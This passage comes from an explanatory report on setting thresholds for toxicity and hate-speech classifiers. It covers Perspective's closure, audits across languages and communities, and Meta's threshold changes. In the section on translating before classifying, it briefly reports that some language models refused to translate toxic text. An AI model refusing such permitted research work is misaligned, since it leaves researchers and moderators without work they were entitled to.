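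Setting the new threshold on live traffic is riskier than setting it on stored harmless prompts. An operator could, for example, choose a threshold that flags the same share of all prompts as before, which works if the share of harmful prompts stays constant. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1 to 5 per cent between the two periods, those prompts accounted for most of the allowed alarms, and the threshold was set too high as a result. The false-positive rate fell to between 12 and 31 per cent of its target, and recall was at most 32 per cent.

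### Replacing Perspective

The largest software change will be the end of Perspective, which Jigsaw will keep running until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Sites that do nothing will stop receiving scores. With the Talk plugin, for instance, comments could then go through unchecked.

The closure also affects a large body of research. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 18 of them critiques of the tool. Of the other 223, 83 tested it against other classifiers or against labelled data. The remaining 140 relied on it as a measuring instrument:

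| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat these measurements on new text. When researchers used Perspective to filter training data, its scores at the time determined which text the language model learned from. Re-scoring the data later can't change which text that was.

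Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets. Researchers can use this archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same text. If 4 per cent of a relevant collection scored above 0.8 on Perspective, they could set the new classifier's threshold so that it also flags 4 per cent. Both classifiers would then raise the same number of alarms on that collection, but they might flag different texts, so recall could still differ.

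Some vendors suggest that changing services is simpler than this. Moderation API's *Perspective API ends Dec 31. Here is the drop-in alternative* lists reusing existing thresholds as a migration step, on the grounds that both services return scores from 0 to 1. The company's FAQ is more cautious and mentions "minor tuning", and the company offers to check the new scores against a customer's historical data. That check is necessary because a shared score range does not make the thresholds equivalent.

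Suppose a second service returns the square of the first service's scores. Both sets of scores run from 0 to 1 and rank every comment in the same order. But a comment that scores 0.85 on the first service scores 0.72 on the second and no longer raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.8. The second service would need a threshold of 0.64 to flag the same comments.

The problem remains even if both services are perfectly calibrated, because they may be calibrated to different base rates. By the odds formula, a comment that scores 0.80 on a service calibrated on a collection that is 50 per cent toxic would score 0.31 on one calibrated on a collection that is 10 per cent toxic.

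The scores may also measure different things. Jigsaw described a Perspective score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. OpenAI's scores express the model's confidence that content violates OpenAI's policy. In an older version of its documentation, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, OpenAI told developers not to interpret them as probabilities. A threshold may not carry over even between two scores from the same supplier. In its guide to a Perspective plugin for its forum software, Discourse explains that the standard toxicity score can flag a friendly message containing a swear word, while the severe-toxicity score does not. It suggests that users can lower the threshold for severe toxicity to 0.7.

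Operators can find an equivalent threshold by scoring a sample of their own comments with both services, ideally with human labels as well. They have until 31 December to collect the Perspective scores.

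## Audits against human labels across platforms, languages and communities

Re-scoring old text can show that a classifier has changed, but an operator needs fresh human labels to find out how much harm it catches. In a field audit, researchers collect items from the setting in question, have people label them, and compare the labels with the scores. The audits don't support lowering the threshold in every new setting. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hate in one collection and flagged two in five of the harmless posts in another.

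### One day of Twitter

Researchers usually test hate speech classifiers on collections whose topics and share of hate differ greatly from those of a real platform. To avoid this, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the *HATEDAY* test set from all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, leaving out retweets. They drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users write mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000.

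Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the tweet got the majority label. A hateful tweet attacked or threatened people because of a characteristic such as gender, religion or political allegiance. Insults and swearing without such a target counted as offensive. The share of hateful tweets averaged 0.7 per cent and ranged from 0.2 per cent in Kenya to 1.7 per cent in India.

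Tonneau and colleagues compared these labels with scores from Perspective, public hate speech classifiers and two small language models released in 2024, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. For Perspective, they used the identity attack score, which is closer to hate speech than the general toxicity score.

The main measure was average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet when tweets are ranked from highest score to lowest. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the base rate. Across all the classifiers and samples, average precision was 9.4 per cent on HateDay, compared with 40 per cent on academic data sets and 87.2 per cent on HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test known weaknesses.

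Average precision depends on the base rate, so this fall does not by itself mean that the classifiers ranked tweets less well. In the earlier bell-curve example, with an AUROC of 0.92, average precision is about 85 per cent if 30 per cent of items are harmful. At HateDay's base rate of 0.7 per cent, the same two curves give about 22 per cent.

The base rate may also explain much of the difference between countries and languages. These are Perspective's results for the samples whose share of hateful tweets Tonneau and colleagues report:

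| Sample | Hateful tweets | Average precision, academic data | Average precision, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| German | 1.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| United States | 0.5% | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| English | 0.4% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 31.6% | 9.1% |

Average precision on real tweets falls roughly in proportion to the share of hateful tweets, and in every row it is roughly 20 to 45 times what a random ranking would achieve. Tonneau and colleagues prefer a different explanation. Classifiers did better where the targets of hate in academic data sets matched the targets on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples, while the amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. But the sample from India had both a good match and the highest share of hateful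 tweets, and a simple correlation across 12 samples can't separate the two explanations.

HateDay also contains some of the best evidence that a classifier can carry over to a new setting. In French, Perspective's average precision was 40.1 per cent on academic data and 37.7 per cent on the random tweets. Fewer than 2 per cent of tweets in any sample were hateful, so Perspective must have ranked the French tweets very well to come so close to its academic result. In Spanish, its average precision fell from 50.9 to 34.1 per cent, a much smaller drop than in English. Perspective also beat the public hate speech classifiers in every language except German. Tonneau and colleagues attribute its better results to its design for real-world use and unfamiliar data.

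### How much hate a moderator would find

An operator can't use average precision to work out how many moderators to hire, so Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much hate a platform would catch if people read only the highest-scoring tweets. With the best classifier for each sample, reading the top 1 per cent of tweets would catch 20 to 40 per cent of the hate in most samples. Reading the top 10 per cent would catch 70 to 90 per cent in most samples, but only 40 per cent in Turkish, which Perspective did not officially support.

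In a typical sample of 20,000 tweets, about 140 are hateful. Moderators who read the 200 highest-scoring tweets would find between 28 and 56 of them, or 14 to 28 per cent of what they read. If they read the top 2,000, they would find 98 to 126, or about one hateful tweet in every 16 to 20. Reviewing the same share, 10 per cent, of all English tweets on that day would mean reading 5.1 million.

The bell curves from the earlier example give similar results. At a base rate of 0.7 per cent, the top 1 per cent of items contains 33 per cent of the harm and the top 10 per cent contains 76 per cent. Even a fairly good ranking would therefore be expected to have low precision on HateDay, because harm is very rare there. An operator can change the threshold to flag 2,000 tweets instead of 200, but no threshold will produce a short list that contains most of the hate. No threshold gave both precision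 and recall above 50 per cent in any sample, so Tonneau and colleagues advise against letting these classifiers remove tweets without human review.

The figures are less certain where hate is rarest. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. If a classifier caught 80 per cent of them, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. Platforms may do better than the public tools because they have private classifiers and data, such as users' histories.

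### Which hate the classifiers missed

A classifier can catch some kinds of hate and miss others on the same day in the same language, which a low base rate can't explain. Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if its score was outside the top 1 per cent. Political hate made up a larger share of the missed tweets than of all hateful tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender-based hate did so in seven. Religious hate made up a smaller share of the misses in 10 samples, and racial hate did so in eight.

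The kinds of hate that the classifiers missed are roughly those underrepresented in academic data sets. In two-thirds of the samples, political hate was more common on Twitter than in academic data. Its share of all hate ranged from zero in the Arabic sample to 66 per cent in the German one. In India, 41 per cent of the hate was religious. Recall can therefore differ between countries even if a classifier treats each kind of hate the same way everywhere.

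The annotators also disagreed more often about the missed tweets than about hateful tweets in general. Some of the misses were therefore borderline cases that other annotators might have labelled differently.

Offensive tweets without a protected target caused many of the false alarms, making up an average of 32.3 per cent of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the list. Raising the threshold doesn't remove these false alarms, because the offensive tweets score as high as the hateful ones. They are also more common than hateful tweets, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese. Precision would be much higher under a policy that bans all insults, because many of these alarms would count as correct.

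### Incivility in Congress and on the news

Perspective also did poorly at detecting political incivility in tweets by members of Congress. *Incivility or Invalidity?* (Gervais, Dye and Chin, 2025) compared its scores with human judgements, and no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33, according to Hartmann and colleagues' review of research on Perspective.

Since this is the best result at any threshold, choosing a new one can't improve it. At every threshold, either precision or recall was 33 per cent or lower. But the figure says less about the ranking than it seems to, because F1 also depends on the base rate. Flagging every tweet gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $\pi$, so

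$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

If 20 per cent of the tweets were uncivil, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.33, and Perspective's scores would have added nothing. The uncivil share can't have been much higher than that, or flagging everything would have beaten the best result. If 1 per cent were uncivil, an F1 of 0.33 would be respectable, since the bell curves with an AUROC of 0.92 have a best F1 of about 0.32 at that base rate.

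The mismatch between toxicity and incivility labels is another reason to expect errors. Perspective's raters looked for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments, while coders of political incivility may look for something else. Hartmann and colleagues say that researchers often use toxicity scores to measure incivility without mentioning the difference.

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) found a similar problem when it compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of how civil American news was. It concluded that toxicity models were inadequate for this purpose, partly because they associated incivility with words common in the news, especially descriptions of people's identity. A polite news programme about a minority could therefore score as less civil than one about the weather.

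### Five commercial services

HateDay covers only one commercial service. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They tested these services on four existing human-labelled datasets between March and August 2024, using about five million queries.

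Two of the collections, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), focus on implicit hate, which uses stereotypes, irony or coded language instead of slurs. Some of ToxiGen's sentences are machine-written, while SBIC contains real posts. The other two, Civil Comments and HateXplain, contain more explicit abuse, and the texts in Civil Comments are longer. About half the items in each collection are hateful or toxic. Each cell in the table gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate (the share of harmful items that raised no alarm).

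| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7%, 52% | 13%, 25% | 8%, 8% | 44%, 20% |
| Google | 39%, 36% | 50%, 22% | 58%, 2% | 77%, 4% |
| Microsoft | 16%, 64% | 32%, 42% | 20%, 28% | 61%, 10% |
| OpenAI | 6%, 54% | 9%, 53% | 17%, 26% | 41%, 9% |
| Perspective | 1%, 75% | 22%, 55% | 3%, 21% | 42%, 21% |

(For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the paper gives a miss rate of 33.2 per cent, but its accuracy and F1 figures for the same test imply about 54 per cent.)

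Every service missed a larger share of the implicit hate than of the toxic comments in Civil Comments. On HateXplain, false alarms were a bigger problem than misses for all five services. An operator who kept the same service and threshold but moved from a site with coded hate to one with short, crude posts could therefore see the main error change from misses to false alarms. Google was the exception because it raised many false alarms on every collection.

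These rates probably make the services look better than they would on a real platform, because for Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues used only items on which all the raters agreed. This excluded the borderline cases that a platform has to decide. The researchers also had to match each service's categories of harm to each collection's labels, and used the highest of the relevant scores, which makes alarms more likely than using a single category would.

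### Where a lower threshold would help

The audit reports AUROC as well as error rates, so readers can see which failures come from the threshold. On Civil Comments, Amazon and Perspective ranked comments about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.974 and 0.972. Amazon missed 8 per cent of toxic comments and Perspective missed 21 per cent, but Perspective raised fewer false alarms. Most of this difference came from where the threshold fell on each service's scale. Lowering Perspective's threshold would probably have brought its balance of errors close to Amazon's.

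Perspective's poor result on ToxiGen is also partly a threshold failure. Its AUROC was 0.829, higher than Amazon's 0.792, yet it missed 75 per cent of the hate while Amazon missed 52 per cent. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.829 would allow a threshold with a miss rate and a false-positive rate of about 25 per cent each. Such a threshold would work much better on a collection that is half hateful. But at HateDay's base rate of 0.7 per cent, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct, so most platforms could not use it to catch implicit hate.

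Google's classifier had an AUROC of 0.522 on HateXplain, barely better than chance. Raising its threshold would therefore remove correct alarms at nearly the same rate as false ones.

Results for particular groups also differed widely between services. Hartmann and colleagues calculated a version of AUROC for each group, using data in which half the items concerned the group and the rest came from the whole collection. For ToxiGen sentences about people with disabilities, Google scored 0.41 and OpenAI 0.93. For sentences about Jewish people, Google scored 0.49 and OpenAI 0.86. Google flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 of the alarms were false.

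Most of the services often missed hate against disabled people, and moderation was most accurate for women overall. Otherwise, one service may handle a group badly while another handles it well, so the operator has to check each group with the service it uses.

### Identity words, counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

Differences between groups in an audit can be misleading, because the dataset may contain harder examples for one group than for another. To address this, Hartmann and colleagues made pairs of sentences that differed only in the word for the group, for example by replacing a word for a majority group with one for a minority. They made 25,738 pairs from artificial sentences and 9,190 from HateXplain.

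Most minority terms raised the score, though often only slightly. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised it in every sample and service, while terms for Latinx people usually lowered it. The subgroup of terms for gay people raised it by 0.24 on average. With that increase, a sentence that scored 0.30 with the majority term would score 0.54 and raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. If the score rose by the same amount in every sentence about a group, the ranking within that group would not change, so a group-specific threshold could in principle correct for the increase.

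Other false alarms are harder to correct by changing the threshold. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain and sorted them by cause. Counterspeech (replies that challenge hate) made up 6 to 9 per cent of the false alarms, depending on the service. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up as much as 10 per cent for OpenAI and none for Google or Perspective. Neutral sentences that merely named a group were more common, at 6 to 27 per cent, as were descriptive statements, at 9 to 35 per cent.

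These percentages are shares of the errors, so an operator can't use them to estimate how likely a given piece of counterspeech is to raise an alarm. A service could have a low share because it handles counterspeech well or because it makes many other mistakes. The researchers also disagreed with some of the original labels, judging 2 to 13 per cent of the false alarms to be real hate and 7 to 12 per cent of the misses to be harmless. Some of the measured errors are therefore mistakes in the labels, and even a perfect classifier would have scored below 100 per cent.

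Counterspeech often repeats the words it objects to, so it can score as high as the original insult. Tonneau and colleagues found the same problem in HateDay, where many of the highest-scoring neutral tweets quoted or mentioned hate speech. Reclaimed slurs can be impossible to separate from abuse with any threshold, because Perspective scored a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. If a friend and a harasser send the same sentence, both messages get the same score.

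Implicit hate made up 19 to 28 per cent of the misses, and new or indirect names for a group made up another 8 to 15 per cent. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" tended to lower the score of a hateful sentence. The services relied heavily on identity words, which helps explain why the same software can flag harmless discussion of a group and miss harmful text when the writer avoids naming the group.

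### German, Hindi and translation into English

Perspective supported 18 languages, but its scores were not comparable across them. *Toxic Bias* (2023) compared scores for Twitter conversations and random Wikipedia summaries in several languages. German texts consistently scored higher than texts in any other language, whatever their content.

Lee's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool* describes an experiment in which a team translated German tweets into English and used Perspective to score both versions for toxicity. The German originals scored 8.5 per cent higher on average. At Perspective's default moderation threshold, that difference could lead a platform to flag German speakers four times as often as English speakers for the same content.

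A modest difference in the average score can greatly change the share of tweets that trigger an alarm, because only a few tweets score above a high threshold. Suppose English scores follow a bell curve and 1 per cent of them exceed the threshold. If German scores follow the same curve shifted up by 0.58 standard deviations, 4 per cent of them exceed it.

Nogara and colleagues looked for a simple cause of the high scores but found none. Neither the common German word "die" ("the") nor any other particular word explained them. Unusual letters such as ä and ö were an unlikely cause, because texts in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese showed no similar rise.

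The translation experiment had no human labels, so it can't show which version's scores were more accurate. Translation may also have softened some tweets. But Wikipedia summaries are rarely toxic in any language, and they scored higher in German too, which suggests the German scores were too high.

This failure looks fixable with a higher threshold for German. On HateDay, Perspective's average precision was about 19 times the base rate in German and 25 times in English, so it could still pick out hateful German tweets. This is only a rough guide, because HateDay used the identity-attack score and the German study used the toxicity score. If the toxicity score ranks German posts about as well, a higher threshold would remove most of the extra alarms. An operator could find that threshold by scoring a sample of German posts and their English translations, then choosing the one that flags the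 same share of the German posts as the English threshold flags of the translations.

A classifier makes the opposite error when it doesn't recognise abusive words. Hartmann and colleagues' review of Perspective cites a test by Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021), in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. To catch the Hindi word, a platform would have to lower its threshold to about 0.10, which would probably flag many harmless posts too. The platform instead needs to train the classifier to recognise the word, or translate the word before scoring it.

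Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested whether translating text into English helps classifiers detect harm. They collected human-labelled data in 17 languages, including Amharic and Ukrainian, and ran eight open classifiers and four translation systems. They then compared the best result from scoring the text in its original language with the best result from translating it and using a classifier that supports English.

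Translating text before classifying it gave a higher AUROC in 13 of 16 languages when the classifiers for the original language were trained on other kinds of data. When a classifier was trained on data from the same collection as the test data, translation gave a higher AUROC in only three of seven languages. An operator with labelled examples from its own platform may therefore do better to train a classifier on them than to translate, but few operators have such examples in less common languages.

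This comparison favoured translation, because Bell and colleagues could pair each English classifier with four translation systems and kept the best pair. When they used a single multilingual classifier for both approaches, translating first still did better in 12 of 16 languages. The benefit was larger for languages with more text on the web and better translations, so the method helps least where labelled data are likely to be scarcest. Some language models also refused to translate toxic text.

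AUROC involves no threshold, so an operator can't use these results to choose one. Translation changes the text the classifier scores, and translation systems may differ in how much they soften or sharpen an insult. An operator who adopts the method, or later changes the translation system, would need to check the threshold again on translated posts.

### Harm that general detectors do not recognise

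All these audits assume that one set of labels can serve everyone in a setting. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to label a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic. Tuning a classifier to individual users improved its accuracy by 86 per cent on average. A threshold that works well for the average rater can therefore miss much of what a particular group considers harmful.

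The most extreme example comes from *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026), which studied how image generators depict blind people and people with dwarfism. Disability experts wrote guidelines for each community, listing harms such as blindfolds on blind people during everyday activities, or adults with dwarfism shown as children or fantasy characters. Two disability organisations helped refine the guidelines.

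Xu and colleagues then gave three image generators 400 prompts from each community, in which members had described how they wanted to appear in everyday scenes, and collected 2,400 images. Existing detectors, such as LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, classified all the images as safe. The disability experts found that 32.2 per cent of the images of blind people and 37.5 per cent of the images of people with dwarfism broke the guidelines.

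By the experts' labels, the detectors caught none of the harm. They may still have followed their own policies correctly, because those policies cover matters such as violence, sexual content and hate, and a blindfold violates none of them. The experts' definition of harm differs from the one in the policies, so a threshold chosen for general safety has no clear meaning for the harm the experts labeled.

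Adding the community's guidelines to the instructions did not solve the problem. Some types of model still had an F1 near zero, whereas random guessing at the correct base rate would have scored 0.32 for one community and 0.37 for the other. A lower threshold might have helped, but Xu and colleagues tested safe-or-unsafe verdicts, so their results can't show how well the models ranked the images.

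Examples and more specific questions helped more, bringing GPT-4o to an F1 of 0.50 for one community and 0.78 for the other. Smaller models reached 0.48 and 0.59 after training on fewer than 100 labelled images per community. General detectors score about 0.9 on the harms they were built for, so a large gap remained.

One expert labeled each image in the full set. In a check of 100 images, agreement between experts, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was nearly perfect for dwarfism (0.97) and lower for blindness (0.65). Xu and colleagues chose researchers who work closely with the two communities as the experts, to avoid exposing community members to offensive images. The results also cover only images from three generators, so they don't estimate how often general text classifiers miss abuse of disabled people.

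The guidelines will have to change as image generators improve and make new mistakes. When Xu and colleagues added or removed definitions of harm after training, the models' performance changed, and they expect that keeping such detectors up to date may require frequent retraining.

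## Records from deployed platforms and AI services

An outside audit can measure a classifier's errors on a sample, but usually only the operator knows which threshold it is using, when it changed and why. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is an exception. Journalists, a US senator and Meta's Oversight Board documented how it lowered its thresholds in late 2023, and the company announced that it would raise them in 2025.

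### Lower thresholds after 7 October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Newley, 2023) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into Meta's response. Managers first turned up the automatic filters for the region. When hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, managers turned the filters up again for those territories only.

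The percentages come from second-hand accounts. In a letter to Meta that cites the Journal, the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024) wrote that Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its software gave an 80 per cent certainty, and that it lowered this threshold to 25 per cent for users in the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta cut the threshold from 80 to 40 per cent after comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories increased five- to tenfold. The two accounts probably describe successive cuts, first to 40 per cent for the region and then to 25 per cent for the Palestinian territories. Meta told Warren in January 2024 that it had lowered the confidence level for automatic action but, according to her letter, did not acknowledge a lower threshold for the Palestinian territories than for the rest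 of the region.

If the scores were true probabilities, Elkan's cost rule would imply that Meta first treated a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss, and later treated a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm.

But the surge could justify a lower threshold even if Meta's priorities stayed the same. If the scores were accurate before the attack and the odds that a comment was hateful then rose sixfold, the odds formula gives a comment that scored 0.40 an 80 per cent chance of being hateful. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 per cent would therefore keep the required certainty at 80 per cent. A cut to 25 per cent would need a twelvefold rise. This reasoning assumes pure label shift, which is doubtful at the start of a war, when people quote threats to condemn them and new slogans appear.

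Meta gave a different reason to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews a small number of Meta's moderation decisions and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. According to the Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta lowered its thresholds to put safety first, because harmful posts might otherwise escape detection or arrive when too few people were available to review them. The change also made wrongful removals more likely. The Board lists four affected policies, covering graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. Meta told the Board that the measures applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages.

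Equal thresholds would still have led to unequal treatment, because the classifiers worked better in some languages than in others. Newley reports that Meta's tools had trouble with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic and sometimes lacked enough Hebrew data to work effectively. According to the Office of Elizabeth Warren, Meta admitted internally in October 2023 that it was not using its classifier for hostile Hebrew speech on Instagram because the classifier did not work well enough. Lowering the threshold would have had no effect while that classifier was not in use. Under equal thresholds, Arabic speakers would have faced more of the false alarms, and hostile Hebrew comments would more often have gone undetected.

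The published counts can't confirm this. Meta told Warren that in the nine days after the attack it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million pieces of content in Hebrew and Arabic. That total combines the two languages, and it combines removals with warning labels. It also can't show what the lower thresholds achieved without the number of mistakes and the number of pieces the old thresholds would have caught anyway.

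### What the Oversight Board found

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. The video showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and its caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed it without human review for breaking the rules on graphic violence. The software then rejected the user's appeal, also without human review, because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

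Meta reversed its decision only after the Board took up the case. It then said it could not conclusively tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited outside medical settings, and restored the post behind a warning screen. The Board agreed with the restoration in December 2023 but objected to Meta's decision to stop recommending the video to adults.

The case is weaker evidence about the lower threshold than it first appears. The Oversight Board says only that the change "may have" made the problem worse. The Board did not publish the video's score, but if it was high enough for the appeal to be rejected, it might well have been above the old threshold too, in which case restoring that threshold would not have prevented the video's removal.

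A perfect detector of internal organs could also have made this mistake, because the score measured whether an image was graphic and the correct decision depended on why someone had posted it. Meta acknowledged that even if organs had been visible, the video should have stayed up with a warning because the user had posted it to raise awareness. But the written rule for such videos did not offer that option, and the Oversight Board found that Meta's automated systems did not appear to be set up to apply it.

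In a companion case, the Board overturned Meta's removal of a Facebook video in which an Israeli woman begged her kidnappers not to kill her. After the attack, Meta's policy was to remove such images to protect the hostages. Around 20 October it began to allow them for certain purposes, such as condemning the kidnapping or calling for the hostages' release, but only from accounts on a list that receives extra review. On 16 November it extended the exception to all accounts, but only for content posted after that date. The correct label for the same video therefore depended on the date and the account, a concept shift within six weeks. An error rate measured in early October would no longer have applied in late November.

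Average daily appeals to the Board about the Middle East and North Africa also almost tripled in the weeks after the attack, according to PBS. More posts, more removals and a higher share of wrong removals would each increase appeals. The two cases cannot show how much each contributed, because the Board chose them for their importance and as examples of common types of appeal, not as a random sample of removals.

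### No public record of a return to the old thresholds

Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but the Oversight Board notes in both decisions that they were still in place on 11 December 2023, more than two months after the attack. The Board made no recommendations, so Meta had no further steps to report on, and the company told PBS that there would be no more updates to the case.

In a March 2024 letter, Warren asked Meta to list every change in the past five years similar to its October 2023 threshold changes, with the place, dates, language, new threshold, reason and number of posts affected. With that list, researchers could compare removals before and after each change. Meta's later progress reports on human rights in Israel and Palestine track recommendations that a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, made after studying Meta's moderation during violence in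 May 2021. They don't include the list or mention the October 2023 thresholds.

Meta (2024) also says the company assigned more moderation resources to Hebrew after the attack and routed Arabic posts more precisely. According to Meta (2025), a system launched in November 2024 sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after. Citing limited resources, it also dropped a proposal to track how common antisemitic, Islamophobic and similar attacks on particular groups are. Without figures for each group, outsiders can't tell whether a threshold change protects one group but fails another.

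The Board had separately asked Meta to explain publicly how it decides whether to do nothing, send a post to a reviewer or remove it automatically. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta marked the recommendation complete after updating several web pages. Its summary mentions thresholds only for action against accounts, not the classifier score at which Meta automatically removes a post.

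### Higher thresholds in 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change in the opposite direction. The company would use its automatic filters mainly for illegal content and serious violations, wait for a user report before acting on minor ones, and require much higher confidence before removing anything. He gave wrongful removals as the reason and acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

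Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. At millions of removals a day, that would be at least hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had since halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. By August, the reduction had passed 75 per cent on a weekly basis, according to *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

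Higher thresholds were only one cause. Meta also switched off some systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers additional signals and required several layers of review before some removals. It has not published the effect of each change, so outsiders cannot use the 75 per cent figure to estimate the effect of higher thresholds alone.

A platform can also make fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts a week, 150 of them wrongly. It then cuts its mistakes by 75 per cent, to about 38, and precision rises from 85 to 91 per cent. It must now be removing only about 420 posts a week. About 380 of those break the rules, less than half of the 850 it correctly removed before. Meta reported fewer removals across a range of policies in early 2025, but not how many of the posts it no longer removed broke its rules. Some of the drop in correct removals was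 intentional, since Meta had chosen to leave minor violations alone until someone reported them.

For missed harm, the closest thing to a public measure is what Meta calls prevalence. It is the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks the rules, so one widely watched video counts for more than many that nobody sees. Most categories changed little. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Graphic violence changed most:

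| Quarter | Graphic violence, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

For the second quarter of 2025, Meta attributed a further rise to its changes to reduce mistakes and said that it had taken steps to limit the rise. This is direct evidence from an operator that fewer false alarms came with more missed harm. The later figures are harder to interpret because, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the new training affected how reviewers label the samples from which Meta calculates prevalence. Measured prevalence can therefore rise even if users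 see the same videos. The subsequent fall reported in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the rise that Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to events are both measured from this higher level. Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but the published data are not enough to determine how much of the increase came from thresholds, labels or news events.

Even a reliable prevalence figure would not give recall, because it covers only what users saw. A 40 per cent increase in the views of graphic violence that got through would raise prevalence by the same proportion whether Meta had been stopping 95 per cent of potential views or half of them. The share stopped would fall to 93 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second.

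Meta may have changed how it measures prevalence again in 2026. It said in March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to help with the measurement, so the second-quarter figure may not be comparable with earlier ones. If those tools miss the same kinds of harmful posts as the classifiers that remove content, those posts could stay up and also be left out of the prevalence figure.

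### Nine in ten removals correct

In December 2025, Meta began publishing its worldwide precision. It reported third-quarter precision above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the averages were about 91 per cent on Facebook and about 92 per cent on Instagram.

To produce these figures, the company has reviewers re-judge samples of the content it has acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check a sample, with a third to settle disagreements, and that the measure covers most enforcement. The reviewers apply Meta's policy, so a removal that follows the rules counts as correct even if the Oversight Board would consider the rule too strict. The samples exclude posts that Meta left up, so a platform could raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations.

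Meta also says that wrongful removals made up less than 0.1 per cent of all content produced in the quarter. This sounds much better than one removal in ten because it measures the same mistakes against all content, not just removals. If a platform removed 1 per cent of 100 billion posts and a tenth of those removals were wrong, 100 million harmless posts would disappear. Meta's users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in that quarter.

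Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook, but on fewer than 10 million pieces in at least one other category. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume*, overall precision mostly reflects the areas with the most removals, so the company measures precision for smaller groups and adds up the estimated mistakes. A hate speech classifier could become much worse without visibly changing overall precision. A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period, and the company described its rate of mistakes as otherwise consistent.

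### Error rates under the EU Digital Services Act

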